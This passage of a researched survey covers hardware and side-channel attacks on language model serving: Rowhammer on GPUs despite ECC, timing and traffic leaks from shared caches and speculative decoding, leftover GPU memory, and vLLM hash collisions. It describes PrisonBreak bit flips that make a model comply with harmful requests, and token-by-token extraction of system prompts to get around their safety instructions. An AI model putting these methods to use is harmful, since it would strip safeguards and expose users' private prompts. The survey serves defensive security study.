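The first four attacks required ECC to be off. In July 2025, after Lin and colleagues had reported their findings, NVIDIA published a security notice that recommended switching it on. *GPUHammer* reports that ECC slowed machine-learning tests on the A6000, a GDDR6 card, by 3 to 10 per cent. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out GDDR6 cards with ECC off by default.

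On these cards, ECC protects memory in blocks of 16 bytes and repairs any single flip. An attacker therefore has to get at least two flips into the same block, and how often that happens depends on the square of the number of flips. If n flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is roughly

n² / (2B).

Four banks of the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. With 8 flips, the formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance that two fall in the same block, which is why ECC looked sufficient in 2025. With 57,247 flips, it gives 49 such pairs, and the researchers found 53 in their tests with ECC off. For the A5000, the formula gives about 266 pairs, and they found 306, along with two blocks that had three flips.

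They then switched ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not allow it. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. In the missed error, three bits had flipped, but the ECC circuit treated them as a single flip and changed a fourth bit.

A detected error stops the GPU, which may be what an attacker wants. The attack caused about one such error an hour, and the card needs a reset after each. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, the server is unavailable for around five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card had recorded enough errors to qualify for return to the manufacturer as defective, although nothing in it had worn out.

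Detected errors can also lead to a takeover. After detecting an error, the GPU lets running programs continue for about ten milliseconds, during which they can still use the corrupted data. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in exploitable positions. The researchers needed less than one of those ten milliseconds to gain root access, but the IOMMU had to be off. With the one silent error, they gained root access even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

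The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gave root access on all four cards with ECC enabled. The GPUThor paper demonstrates root access with ECC enabled only on the A6000. The A5000 had far more double and triple flips, so it would probably be easier to attack, but nobody has shown it.

ECC is still a serious obstacle for an attacker who only wants to alter weights directly. It repairs single flips, and a double flip stops the model within milliseconds. Only a triple flip would leave a wrong weight in place for later requests, and the A6000 produced a triple flip in four banks. ECC failed to prevent the takeover because an attacker who corrupts a page table needs the wrong value for only a moment.

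The researchers told NVIDIA about *GPUThor* on 29 April 2026 and held back the paper until 25 August. NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises the new advice, which is to keep ECC on, isolate the GPU with the IOMMU, monitor error reports and restrict untrusted programs.

Monitoring should help, because an attack on this scale produces many corrected errors before it produces one the attacker can use. But *GPUThor* found that the corrected-error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped. The card also doesn't replace the damaged row after a silent triple flip, so an operator who watched only for replaced rows would miss the flip. The paper favours stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row opens, both of which require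 new hardware.

### Data-centre GPUs

Large commercial models mostly run on GPUs such as the H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM stacks its memory chips and differs from GDDR6 in other ways. None of these studies caused a bit flip on an HBM card.

However, few such cards have been tested. *GPUHammer* tested four banks of an A100, and *GPUThor* tested one gigabyte of an A30. Both cards are older than the H100. The A100 result is also weak evidence that the card is safe, because it came from a method that found only eight flips on the A6000, where a better method later found tens of thousands.

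HBM may also be vulnerable in principle. Researchers using laboratory test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips by opening a row about 20,000 times. The A100 and H100 have additional error correction inside the memory chips, which could repair single flips before anyone noticed them. This makes an attack harder, but several flips in one block could still get through, as they did on the A6000. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell.

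*GPUThor* also caused no flips on some GDDR6 cards: NVIDIA's A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards and the Ada workstation cards. Memory type alone therefore does not explain which cards resist the attack. The researchers suggest that these cards may have a different built-in defence that the attack's access patterns did not defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all.

The risk to other customers also depends on how a data centre divides its GPUs. To damage another customer's data, an attacker needs some of their own data in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's method of splitting a GPU into separate instances prevents this, and so does confidential computing, which gives a whole GPU to one customer. Time-sharing, in which customers' programs take turns on an undivided GPU, does not prevent it.

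### What altered weights do to a language model

An attacker would usually gain more from a language model that still seemed to work, because people would soon notice one whose accuracy had fallen to zero.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping at most 25 chosen bits can make language models comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse, while otherwise working normally. The user does not need a cleverly worded prompt, because the change is in the model itself. The researchers also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a real GPU, and *GPUBreach* counts it among the few uses of GPU Rowhammer demonstrated before page-table attacks.

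A model with eight billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, so 25 flips would change about one bit in five billion. If those flips were random, they would most likely have no noticeable effect. The harm depends on which bits are flipped. In Rubey and colleagues' agent, damage to a single weight made the agent more likely to obey malicious instructions.

Other researchers have made a language model give false answers of their choosing by flipping fewer than 50 bits. These false answers could be harder to notice than a loss of safety training. An operator can test whether a model still refuses a standard list of harmful requests, but cannot test every fact an attacker might have changed.

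Repeating a request on the same server would not expose an altered weight, but comparing the answer with one from a second server could, if both used repeatable inference and only one had been attacked. Reloading the weights from a clean file removes the change, but the attacker could repeat the attack.

### Who could carry out such an attack

All five GPU attacks start with the attacker running a program on the target's GPU. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't do this, and none of the studies caused flips through prompts. People who share a card with the victim could attack, such as colleagues on a workstation or customers of a cloud provider that time-shares its GPUs. Malicious software on a computer with a vulnerable card could also do it, even if nobody else uses the machine.

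The attacker may also need to know the weights. Crashing a model doesn't require this, since Lin and colleagues flipped bits in different places until the accuracy collapsed. To remove a model's safety training, an attacker has to work out which bits matter, and a copy of the weights helps greatly. Anyone can download an open model's weights. Keeping a company's weights private offers some protection, although *GPUBreach* showed that an attacker who controls the GPU's memory can copy them.

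Flipping 25 particular bits is also much harder than flipping one. Even at the *GPUThor* rate, a given bit has only a 1 in 75,000 chance of lying on a weak cell, so the attacker needs to influence where the model sits in memory or have many suitable bits to choose from. The page-table attacks avoid this difficulty because they require only one well-placed flip to gain control, after which the attacker can change all 25 bits with ordinary writes.

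An attacker with root access has little reason to flip bits, because they can edit the weights, replace the whole model or change the answers on their way to the user. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a company that sells security products, demonstrated how an attacker could alter a model's weights on a server that was already compromised. The demonstration does not show that getting into the server is easy.

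Rowhammer matters because it can give that access to someone who starts without it. On an A6000 with ECC off, an ordinary user's program can gain full control of the computer. No one has demonstrated an equivalent attack on a large model running on H100s that only its operator can program, and an intruder would probably look for stolen passwords or software flaws first. The practical risk is greater for smaller models on shared workstation cards, which are known to be vulnerable and often run with ECC off.

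Attestation would not necessarily reveal any of these changes, because a flip can alter a weight long after the hardware has loaded its code.

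## Timing measurements: what response times reveal about prompts and answers

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU, but someone who wants to learn what other people ask a language model may need only an ordinary customer account or a place on the network from which to watch encrypted traffic. Either can be enough because the time a server takes to handle a request depends partly on the text.

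### Two shortcuts that depend on the text

With prefix caching, the first token arrives sooner if the server already holds the KV cache for the prompt's opening. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a saving of about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 cached tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096, using an eight-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Providers keep cache entries for five minutes to 24 hours, so an unusually fast first token suggests that somebody sent the same opening recently.

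Speculative decoding speeds up the rest of the answer. Normally a large model runs once for every token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is much faster. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and the process starts again from there. Tokens therefore arrive several at a time when the text is easy to predict, such as counting from 1 to 100, and one at a time when the text is hard to predict and most guesses fail.

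Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, while the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy ones. They could not tell which technique OpenAI was using to speed up easy requests.

Another customer of the service can time only their own requests, so they learn about other people mainly through a shared cache. They can learn from a cache hit that someone sent a certain text, but not who sent it. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi network, can see when each encrypted packet arrives and how big it is. Encryption hides the contents but adds only a small fixed number of bytes, so the packet size still reveals the length of the text. The eavesdropper usually also knows whose connection it is.

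### An audit of 17 services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for shared caches (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and timed how long the first token took to arrive. For comparison, the researchers also timed prompts that nobody had sent before, collecting 250 timings of each kind.

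They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let H(t) be the share of possible cache hits that arrived within t, and M(t) the share of certain misses. The test uses the largest gap between the two,

D = max over t of [H(t) − M(t)].

If the service has no shared cache, both sets of times follow the same distribution, so D should be small. With 250 times in each set, the probability of a gap of at least D by chance is roughly e^(−250 D²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10^−8, which means a gap above about 0.27. They used a slightly stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

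Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within a customer's organisation, as its documentation said. OpenAI shared a cache among all customers for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search, but only within organisations for its chat model. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

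The tiny probability applies to 500 measurements taken together, and a single response time is much less conclusive. When the researchers tried to pick out cache hits one by one, their average precision was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The test can also miss a cache. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, but the researchers found no difference in timing.

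### Recovering a prompt token by token

A cache hit only confirms text the attacker already has. To recover an unknown prompt, the attacker has to guess the next token, check for a slightly longer match, and repeat.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, using serving software they ran themselves. They detected a hit on a single token with 99 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent. They recovered system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, with 89 per cent accuracy, using an average of 111 queries per token. At that rate, a 500-token prompt would take about 56,000 queries.

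Even at a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent, 1,000 wrong guesses would produce about three false hits. Each guess also enters the cache, where the attacker can later mistake it for the victim's text. Song and colleagues therefore sent batches of irrelevant requests to push old entries out.

Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts from the commercial services. They could not reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong token ends the attack because every later guess builds on it. They considered the *Early Bird* attack unlikely to be a practical threat at the time, since it ran without network delays and relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect. vLLM's 16-token blocks make extraction harder still, because an attacker must guess a whole block correctly before seeing any change in timing.

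Song and colleagues found it easier to attack semantic caches, which store complete answers and return them for questions with a similar meaning. From one attempt, they could tell with 81.4 per cent accuracy whether someone had asked a similar question, with 4.5 per cent false positives. Five attempts raised accuracy to 95.4 per cent and false positives to 5.6 per cent.

### Caches shared through resellers

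Separating customers' caches works only if the provider can tell the customers apart. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account, and by default it forwards requests under its own credentials, so all OpenRouter users look like one customer to the provider.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, using random prompts that could not match by coincidence. The table shows whether one account could detect another's prompts.

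| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No | Yes, in 100% of requests | No |
| Fireworks | No | Yes, from timing | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, in 4.8% of requests | No |

Only the Fireworks result came from timing. The first token took 0.386 seconds on average after another user had sent the same opening and 0.428 seconds otherwise. Groq and OpenAI state in each response how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't need to time their responses. Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

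Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *KeyPooling*, again using the reported token counts. One customer sent a long random text, a second customer sent the same text, the first sent it again, and the second sent an unrelated text. If only the second and third responses reported cached tokens, as in 0, 1,408, 1,408, 0, this showed that the two customers shared a cache. The first customer's repeat checked that caching was working, so that a failed cache would not be mistaken for a private one.

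On OpenRouter, they found sharing for 12 of 28 popular models, and those 12 carried about a third of the group's traffic. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they did not test the other four. They also examined five open-source programs for running such a reseller, and none gave each customer separate provider credentials by default.

On one reseller's route, the attack recovered an unknown sequence of eight words with 258 requests, including the checks. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew that each word was a single token and one of four options, which left 4^8 = 65,536 possible sequences. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests.

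### What an eavesdropper can tell

Carlini and Nasr trained a program on several hundred of their own requests to recognise the timing pattern of an answer. It could tell with 94.7 per cent accuracy whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random numbers. On Claude 3 Opus its accuracy was only 60 per cent at first, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent once Carlini and Nasr estimated the number of tokens from the packet's size.

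Choosing between two known prompts is an artificially easy task. On the ChatGPT website, the researchers used both timing and size to distinguish medical from programming questions, with 79 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o. About half the time, they identified which of ten languages an answer was written in. Timing profiles can go out of date. After a month, the one for GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, although those for two Claude models still worked.

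They also showed how an attacker could extract a secret number from someone's prompt by adding text to it and observing only the response timing. The attacker adds a yes-or-no question about the first digit, worded so that the large model usually answers correctly and the draft model always answers "no". If the true answer is "yes", the large model rejects the draft and the second token arrives late. The original question worked 56.2 per cent of the time, and the best automatically reworded version worked 97.2 per cent of the time. This test used open models, not a commercial service.

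Packet sizes often reveal more than timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) sent 50 known medical questions to a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away. The server sent each token in its own packet, and the tokens from one round of speculative decoding arrived close together. The researchers added up the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other to estimate how many guessed tokens were correct. They identified the question from packet sizes with up to 77.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 14.4 per cent from timing alone and 2 per cent expected from random guessing. In local tests of three other drafting methods, accuracy fell to between 13 and 43 per cent when the user's wording differed from the attacker's examples.

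An ordinary customer can exploit speculative decoding as well. One method, REST, drafts tokens by looking up matching text in a database, so a group of tokens that arrives together must be in that database. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 sequences in three hours by prompting for text that continued phrases they had already found. The same attack would leak users' conversations if an operator had put them in the database.

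*Whisper Leak*, by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft (2025), is the largest test of commercial services. They sent 28 models 100 different questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating them many times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. Their programs then tried to pick out the money-laundering conversations from encrypted traffic, including wordings the programs had not been trained on. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect detector gets 100 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the programs scored up to 98.6 per cent using packet sizes alone and up to 76.7 per cent using timing alone.

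Real eavesdroppers would encounter the target topic much more rarely. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others, and for 17 of the 28 models they report 100 per cent precision while catching a fifth of the targets. But for four of the 17, including o1-mini, precision drops to 10.5 per cent when the detector has to catch half the targets. One false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated conversations is enough to cause that drop, because it amounts to 4.3 false alarms in 10,000, against an average of half a correct detection. A figure of 100 per cent therefore seems to mean that a test of about this size produced no false alarms, which can't rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to outnumber the correct detections. The researchers advise interpreting the projection conservatively.

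In 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published 60,000 recorded conversations with ten open models. Using only the traffic, they could identify the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy. The abstract gives 76.7 per cent accuracy for identifying the type of request, such as programming or summarising. In a stricter test with unfamiliar prompts and only the response traffic, accuracy was 67.4 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing among the six types. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

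These models ran on the researchers' own server, and the attacker's list of candidates always included the correct model. Accuracy in identifying the model fell slightly as the list grew, from 98.5 per cent with five candidates to 92 per cent with 20.

### Separate caches and their price

The simplest way to protect customers from each other is to give each one a separate cache. vLLM can do this by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the fingerprint it uses to find cached text. Customers with different salts then never share cached text, even if they send identical prompts.

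The cost of giving customers separate caches depends on how much text their requests share. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites data in which 9 to 60 per cent of requests shared an opening with another request from the same user, and up to 30 per cent with one from a different user. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, but coding agents put thousands of tokens of identical public instructions before every request. Sun, Cai and colleagues modelled such traffic and found that complete separation made the input 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, but the operator has to be certain that the shared part contains nothing private.

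Another proposal is to keep one cache and delay every hit until it looks like a miss. Customers would lose the faster response, but the provider would still save computation. Sun and Xiao found that an attacker can get around the delay by sending a few small requests just after the one that tests the cache and timing those instead. This works because a server takes requests from a queue and starts each batch of work as soon as it finishes the last, so when one request needs less work, the requests behind it finish sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

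The researchers tested this while replaying recorded customer traffic at up to half the server's capacity. Their method detected the text in 732 of 733 cases when it was cached, and raised a false alarm in one of 782 cases when it was not. If only one in 1,000 of the texts an attacker tries is in the cache, most alarms could still be false. Allowing for the sample size, the results show only that at least 14 per cent of alarms would be correct. The attack also worked less well when a service spread requests over several servers. When requests rotated among four servers, a single test for a 1,024-token text was little better than guessing.

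Random delays must be long to hide the effect, because the attacker can average over many requests. To reduce the attacker's advantage (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to add delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response.

They also proved a limit on any such scheme. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, a single test gives an attacker an advantage of at most ε, and no response takes longer than R seconds. Sharing that text can then shorten another customer's average wait by at most

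R × k × ε.

With three other accounts, an advantage of 0.01 and a maximum wait of two seconds, that is 0.06 seconds. If the advantage is zero, the customer gains nothing, because any speed-up they could notice would reveal the cached text. The proof covers customers within ordinary rate limits. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that customers who need isolation have separate caches, and that resellers pass on which of their users is which.

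### Hiding the shape of encrypted traffic

Separate caches do not stop eavesdroppers, who observe the answer on its way to the user. A provider can counter them by adding meaningless bytes to packets (padding), sending several tokens together, inserting dummy packets, or sending packets at a constant rate. In the table, the results from Wei and colleagues are accuracies for identifying one of 50 questions with REST, the method that leaked most. Those from McDonald and Bar Or are detection scores for GPT-4o mini, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

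| Defence | Source | Attack before | Attack after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 2% | Packets about 230 times as large |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 27% | Packets about 8 times as large |
| Grouping 20 rounds of tokens | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 52% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
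| Grouping five tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Dummy packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically 2 to 3 times the traffic |

These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, grouping five or more tokens together removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers contacted them. McDonald and Bar Or judge that this padding probably makes current attacks impractical, even though the score in the table remains high.

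Sending one token at exact intervals removes the timing signal. Carlini and Nasr calculated that a packet every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but increase the data sent by 50 to 300 per cent, since many packets would be empty. At 80 milliseconds, the extra data would fall below 10 per cent, but each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. The packets also need to be the same size, or their lengths will still reveal the text.

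### From a leak to a manipulated answer

Measuring response times doesn't change what the model computes, so these leaks concern confidentiality and give no reason to doubt an answer. The cache itself can slightly change the output. Gu and colleagues noticed that after a cache hit, OpenAI's embedding model returned numbers that each differed by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 from the uncached ones, perhaps because the server stored the cached keys and values at lower precision. In a chat model, a difference like that could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, as a change in server load can.

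An attacker may still be able to use what they learn in a later attack. Song and colleagues point out that someone who recovers a system prompt could use it to get around the safety instructions it contains. With the exact wording, an attacker could test attacks on a private copy of a similar model and send the real service only the one that worked. The service might then give an answer its operator meant to prevent, even though the hardware had computed everything correctly.

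Knowing which model a server runs could also help with a bit-flip attack like the one in *PrisonBreak*, because an attacker who recognises an open model can download and study its weights. Traffic can even reveal the particular version. Pouryousef and colleagues correctly identified at least 96.7 per cent of the conversations with each of two models built on the same Qwen3-14B base, one of which had extra training in science.

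None of these studies combined a leak with a bit-flip attack. The attacker would still need to run a program on the same vulnerable GPU as the model. Traffic analysis may add little for someone who can send prompts to the model, since its answers often reveal which model it is.

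## Tests for data left over or wrongly shared between users

A separate prefix cache stops other customers from timing a user's prompts, but programs on the same machine still take turns using the GPU's fast memory and compete for caches, links and memory controllers. Researchers have exploited this sharing to read other users' chatbot answers and to work out which models they were running. There is much less evidence of one user's data getting into another user's results.

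### Memory that nobody cleared

Each processing core of a GPU has a small, fast memory called local memory, where a program keeps the numbers it is using. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear this memory when a program finished. The next program could read the leftover data, even if the two programs belonged to different users.

Trail of Bits, a security company, tested 11 devices from seven makers. It found leftover data on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, and Google found some on Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and tests on Intel hardware showed only zeros.

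The main demonstration used an AMD desktop card with 84 cores and about 5.5 megabytes of local memory, or 64 kilobytes per core. Another user was running a language model with seven billion weights on the same card. Each query leaked about 181 megabytes over the model's 33 or so layers.

Most of the recovered data consisted of fragments of much larger tables. But the input to the last layer, which produces the score for each token, took up only about four kilobytes and fit entirely in local memory. The model was open, so the researchers could download its weights, repeat the last step and read the answer as the model produced it. Their copy was easy to follow, although some words were repeated, missing or wrong, such as "Facebook" in place of another name. The user's own answer was unaffected. Trail of Bits gives no error rate. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers had replaced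 one of the serving program's routines with their own.

The remedy is to clear local memory after each program, before any other program can run. One AMD driver already cleared it, but as a separate step, so another program could run before the memory was cleared. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked. Qualcomm had patched some devices, Imagination had released a fix, and AMD was still investigating. Trail of Bits thought that large cloud providers were probably not exposed, because they rarely let customers share a GPU in this way.

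### Watching a neighbour's memory traffic

Clearing memory does not hide which parts of a shared cache a program has used. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied Apple's M1, where the CPU and GPU share a cache. For every token, a language model looks up one row of a large table, and the row's address determines which part of the cache it occupies. An ordinary program on the same computer could detect which of 128 or 256 parts the model had just used.

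This narrowed each output token to about 12 or 23 of the 3,000 most common tokens. The researchers then used their own copy of the model to pick the most likely one. They recovered 70.5 to 88.9 per cent of the output tokens, depending on the model, subject and method. They also identified the disease or company in a prompt 76.3 to 94.8 per cent of the time, but every prompt contained exactly one name from a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols. Both models were small and old. Rare words would be harder to recover, because the copy would give them low probabilities and many are not among the 3,000 tokens.

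The leaks that researchers have found on data-centre GPUs reveal less. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) found a leak between instances on an H100, even though dividing an NVIDIA GPU into separate instances should keep customers from observing each other. Whenever a program starts a kernel, the GPU issues a command that keeps memory operations in order, and this command slightly delays certain reads in the other instances.

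A language model starts thousands of kernels per answer, in a pattern that depends on its design. From three seconds of these delays, the researchers could tell which of 20 models was running, with an F1 score (which counts both missed and false identifications) of 94 per cent. For one small model, they also found the exact length of the answer 97.4 per cent of the time. Measuring the length required the server to handle one request at a time, because the answers in a larger batch end at different moments and an observer can't tell which length belongs to which prompt. The H200 leaked in the same way. On the older A100 and A30, starting a kernel did not cause the delay, so the attack failed.

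Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found a different leak between instances on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GH200 automatically moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's, and all instances share the counters and the driver that control this. The researchers used delays in these moves to identify 20 language models with up to 94 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. That test also relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which a long-running server produces only once. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue because the information was coarse and because untrusted customers do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers replied that their attack does not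 need a shared link.

Customers with a whole GPU each may still share the connections between GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used traffic on one such connection, NVLink, to identify which of 18 programs, including deep-learning ones, was running, with 97.8 per cent accuracy. They tested only the P100 and V100, which are several generations old, and relied on traffic counters that newer drivers can block.

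GPUs with no link between them can still share the computer's main memory. If a model is too large for its GPU, the server can keep part of the model in main memory, which causes constant traffic. In November 2026, Song, Cao and colleagues showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a program on a second GPU can detect this traffic because its own memory reads take slightly longer.

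The slowdown lasts as long as the model is writing, so it reveals the length of the answer. When the program could tell requests apart, it ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model determined where each answer ended.

Length can also reveal whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are short. This worked in two of three runs with Qwen2.5-14B, with balanced accuracies of 65 and 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did not work with Mistral 7B, which refused only two of 22 requests meant to provoke a refusal.

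The attack is unreliable. It recovered answer lengths in only six of nine runs with the larger models, and it failed when requests overlapped or came within a second of each other. A vLLM server that moved its KV cache to main memory in short bursts did not leak measurably. Operators can prevent the leak by assigning the two customers to different memory controllers. In a test with heavy artificial traffic, this reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 nanoseconds.

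A program can also deliberately slow down others on the same GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on an undivided GPU at the same time. With it on, Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, made another program's matrix multiplication take up to 750 times as long on an A100 and 563 times as long on an H100. They did this by limiting the other program's access to memory, which delays its results but does not change them. A slowdown might still change the wording of an answer indirectly, though nobody appears to have tested this. Requests would queue up, the server would form larger batches, and the rounding could change.

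### What it takes to change another user's answer

The leaks described so far did not alter any answers. Competition for a cache or a link affects how soon a program gets its data, and data left in local memory normally doesn't affect the next program, because that program writes its own numbers there before reading any. To change an answer, one user's data has to replace data that another user's computation reads. Rowhammer can do this by corrupting weights. A serving program can do it without any hardware fault, by giving the model the wrong cached text.

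In February 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw in its prefix caching. vLLM uses hashes to identify text it has already processed, and at the time it used Python's standard hash function. Two different texts can have the same hash, which is called a collision. A change in Python 3.12 made one value used to compute these hashes predictable, so an attacker could more easily construct a text that collided with someone else's. According to Kodem's *CVE-2025-25183*, the model would then use a cache computed from different content.

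Suppose a doctor's prompt starts with a block of text saying that a patient is allergic to penicillin and ends by asking which antibiotic to prescribe. The cache already holds a block, from another prompt, saying that a patient has no known allergies. By coincidence, the two blocks have the same hash.

vLLM computes the hash of the doctor's first block and finds a match. It does not compare the words themselves, so it treats the block as already processed and skips it during prefill. The model never processes the sentence about the allergy. When it reaches the question, its attention draws on the stored keys and values, which come from the other prompt. It therefore answers as if the patient had no known allergies, and may recommend penicillin.

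None of this triggers an error. The GPU computed the stored keys and values correctly, and they have not changed since, so ECC finds nothing wrong. Their number and sizes are also normal. The answer reads well because the model is working properly on the wrong text. A bit flip in the KV cache damages one number, often with little effect on the output, but a false match replaces all the keys and values for the block in every layer.

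If the doctor asks again, the same server will repeat the mistake until the other block leaves its cache. A second server would probably process the real text and give a different answer. The model also computes the rest of the prompt from the wrong context, and the server caches those results, so later requests can reuse them.

Accidental collisions are very rare. The advisory, which Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* reproduces, estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 prompts with an average length of 300. That fits a simple calculation. With 16 tokens per block, each prompt has about 19 blocks and the cache holds about 940,000. A 64-bit hash has 2^64 possible values, so the chance that a new prompt matches a cached block by accident is about

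19 × 940,000 / 2^64 ≈ 10^−12.

A service that handled a billion such requests a day would have one false match about every three years.

MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10, with low harm to integrity and none to confidentiality. These ratings make sense for a deliberate attack, in which the attacker supplies the false text. But in an accidental collision, the text could belong to another customer, and the model might repeat some of it.

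Version 0.7.2 of vLLM made the hashes unpredictable again, so collisions remain possible but are much harder to cause on purpose. The advisory says that a stronger hash function such as SHA-256 would give the best protection but would be slower and use more memory. No one appears to have published a case of this flaw giving a real user a wrong answer, but such an answer would be very hard to recognise.

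Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could corrupt data or make the GPU hang when someone changed how the GPU was divided into instances. The official score counts loss of service but no harm to integrity, which suggests that a crash is the expected result. It is unclear whether the corrupted data could have reached another customer's answer. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw in newer drivers.

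### Conversations that reached the wrong person

The best-known mix-up between users happened in March 2023, when some ChatGPT users found strangers' conversations in their own chat history, as Outlook Business' *Data Breach At ChatGPT?* reported. OpenAI traced this to a bug outside the model, in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply stayed in a connection that several users shared, and the next user's request could receive it.

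The data was correct but went to the wrong person. Users noticed quickly because the chats were not theirs. But after a false match in a prefix cache, the model would still respond to the user's own question, and nothing on the screen would show that it had processed someone else's text.

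## Trials of methods that catch wrong computation

Users get no sign when a chip computes a wrong product inside a matrix multiplication, so operators have to look for these errors. They can test chips separately from normal workloads, or check results while a model is running.

### Tests with known answers

The simplest test is to have a chip run a calculation whose answer is already known. Dixit and colleagues noted in 2021 that such tests take machines out of service. They suggested testing machines already idle for maintenance, or testing every machine at regular intervals, such as every 15 days.

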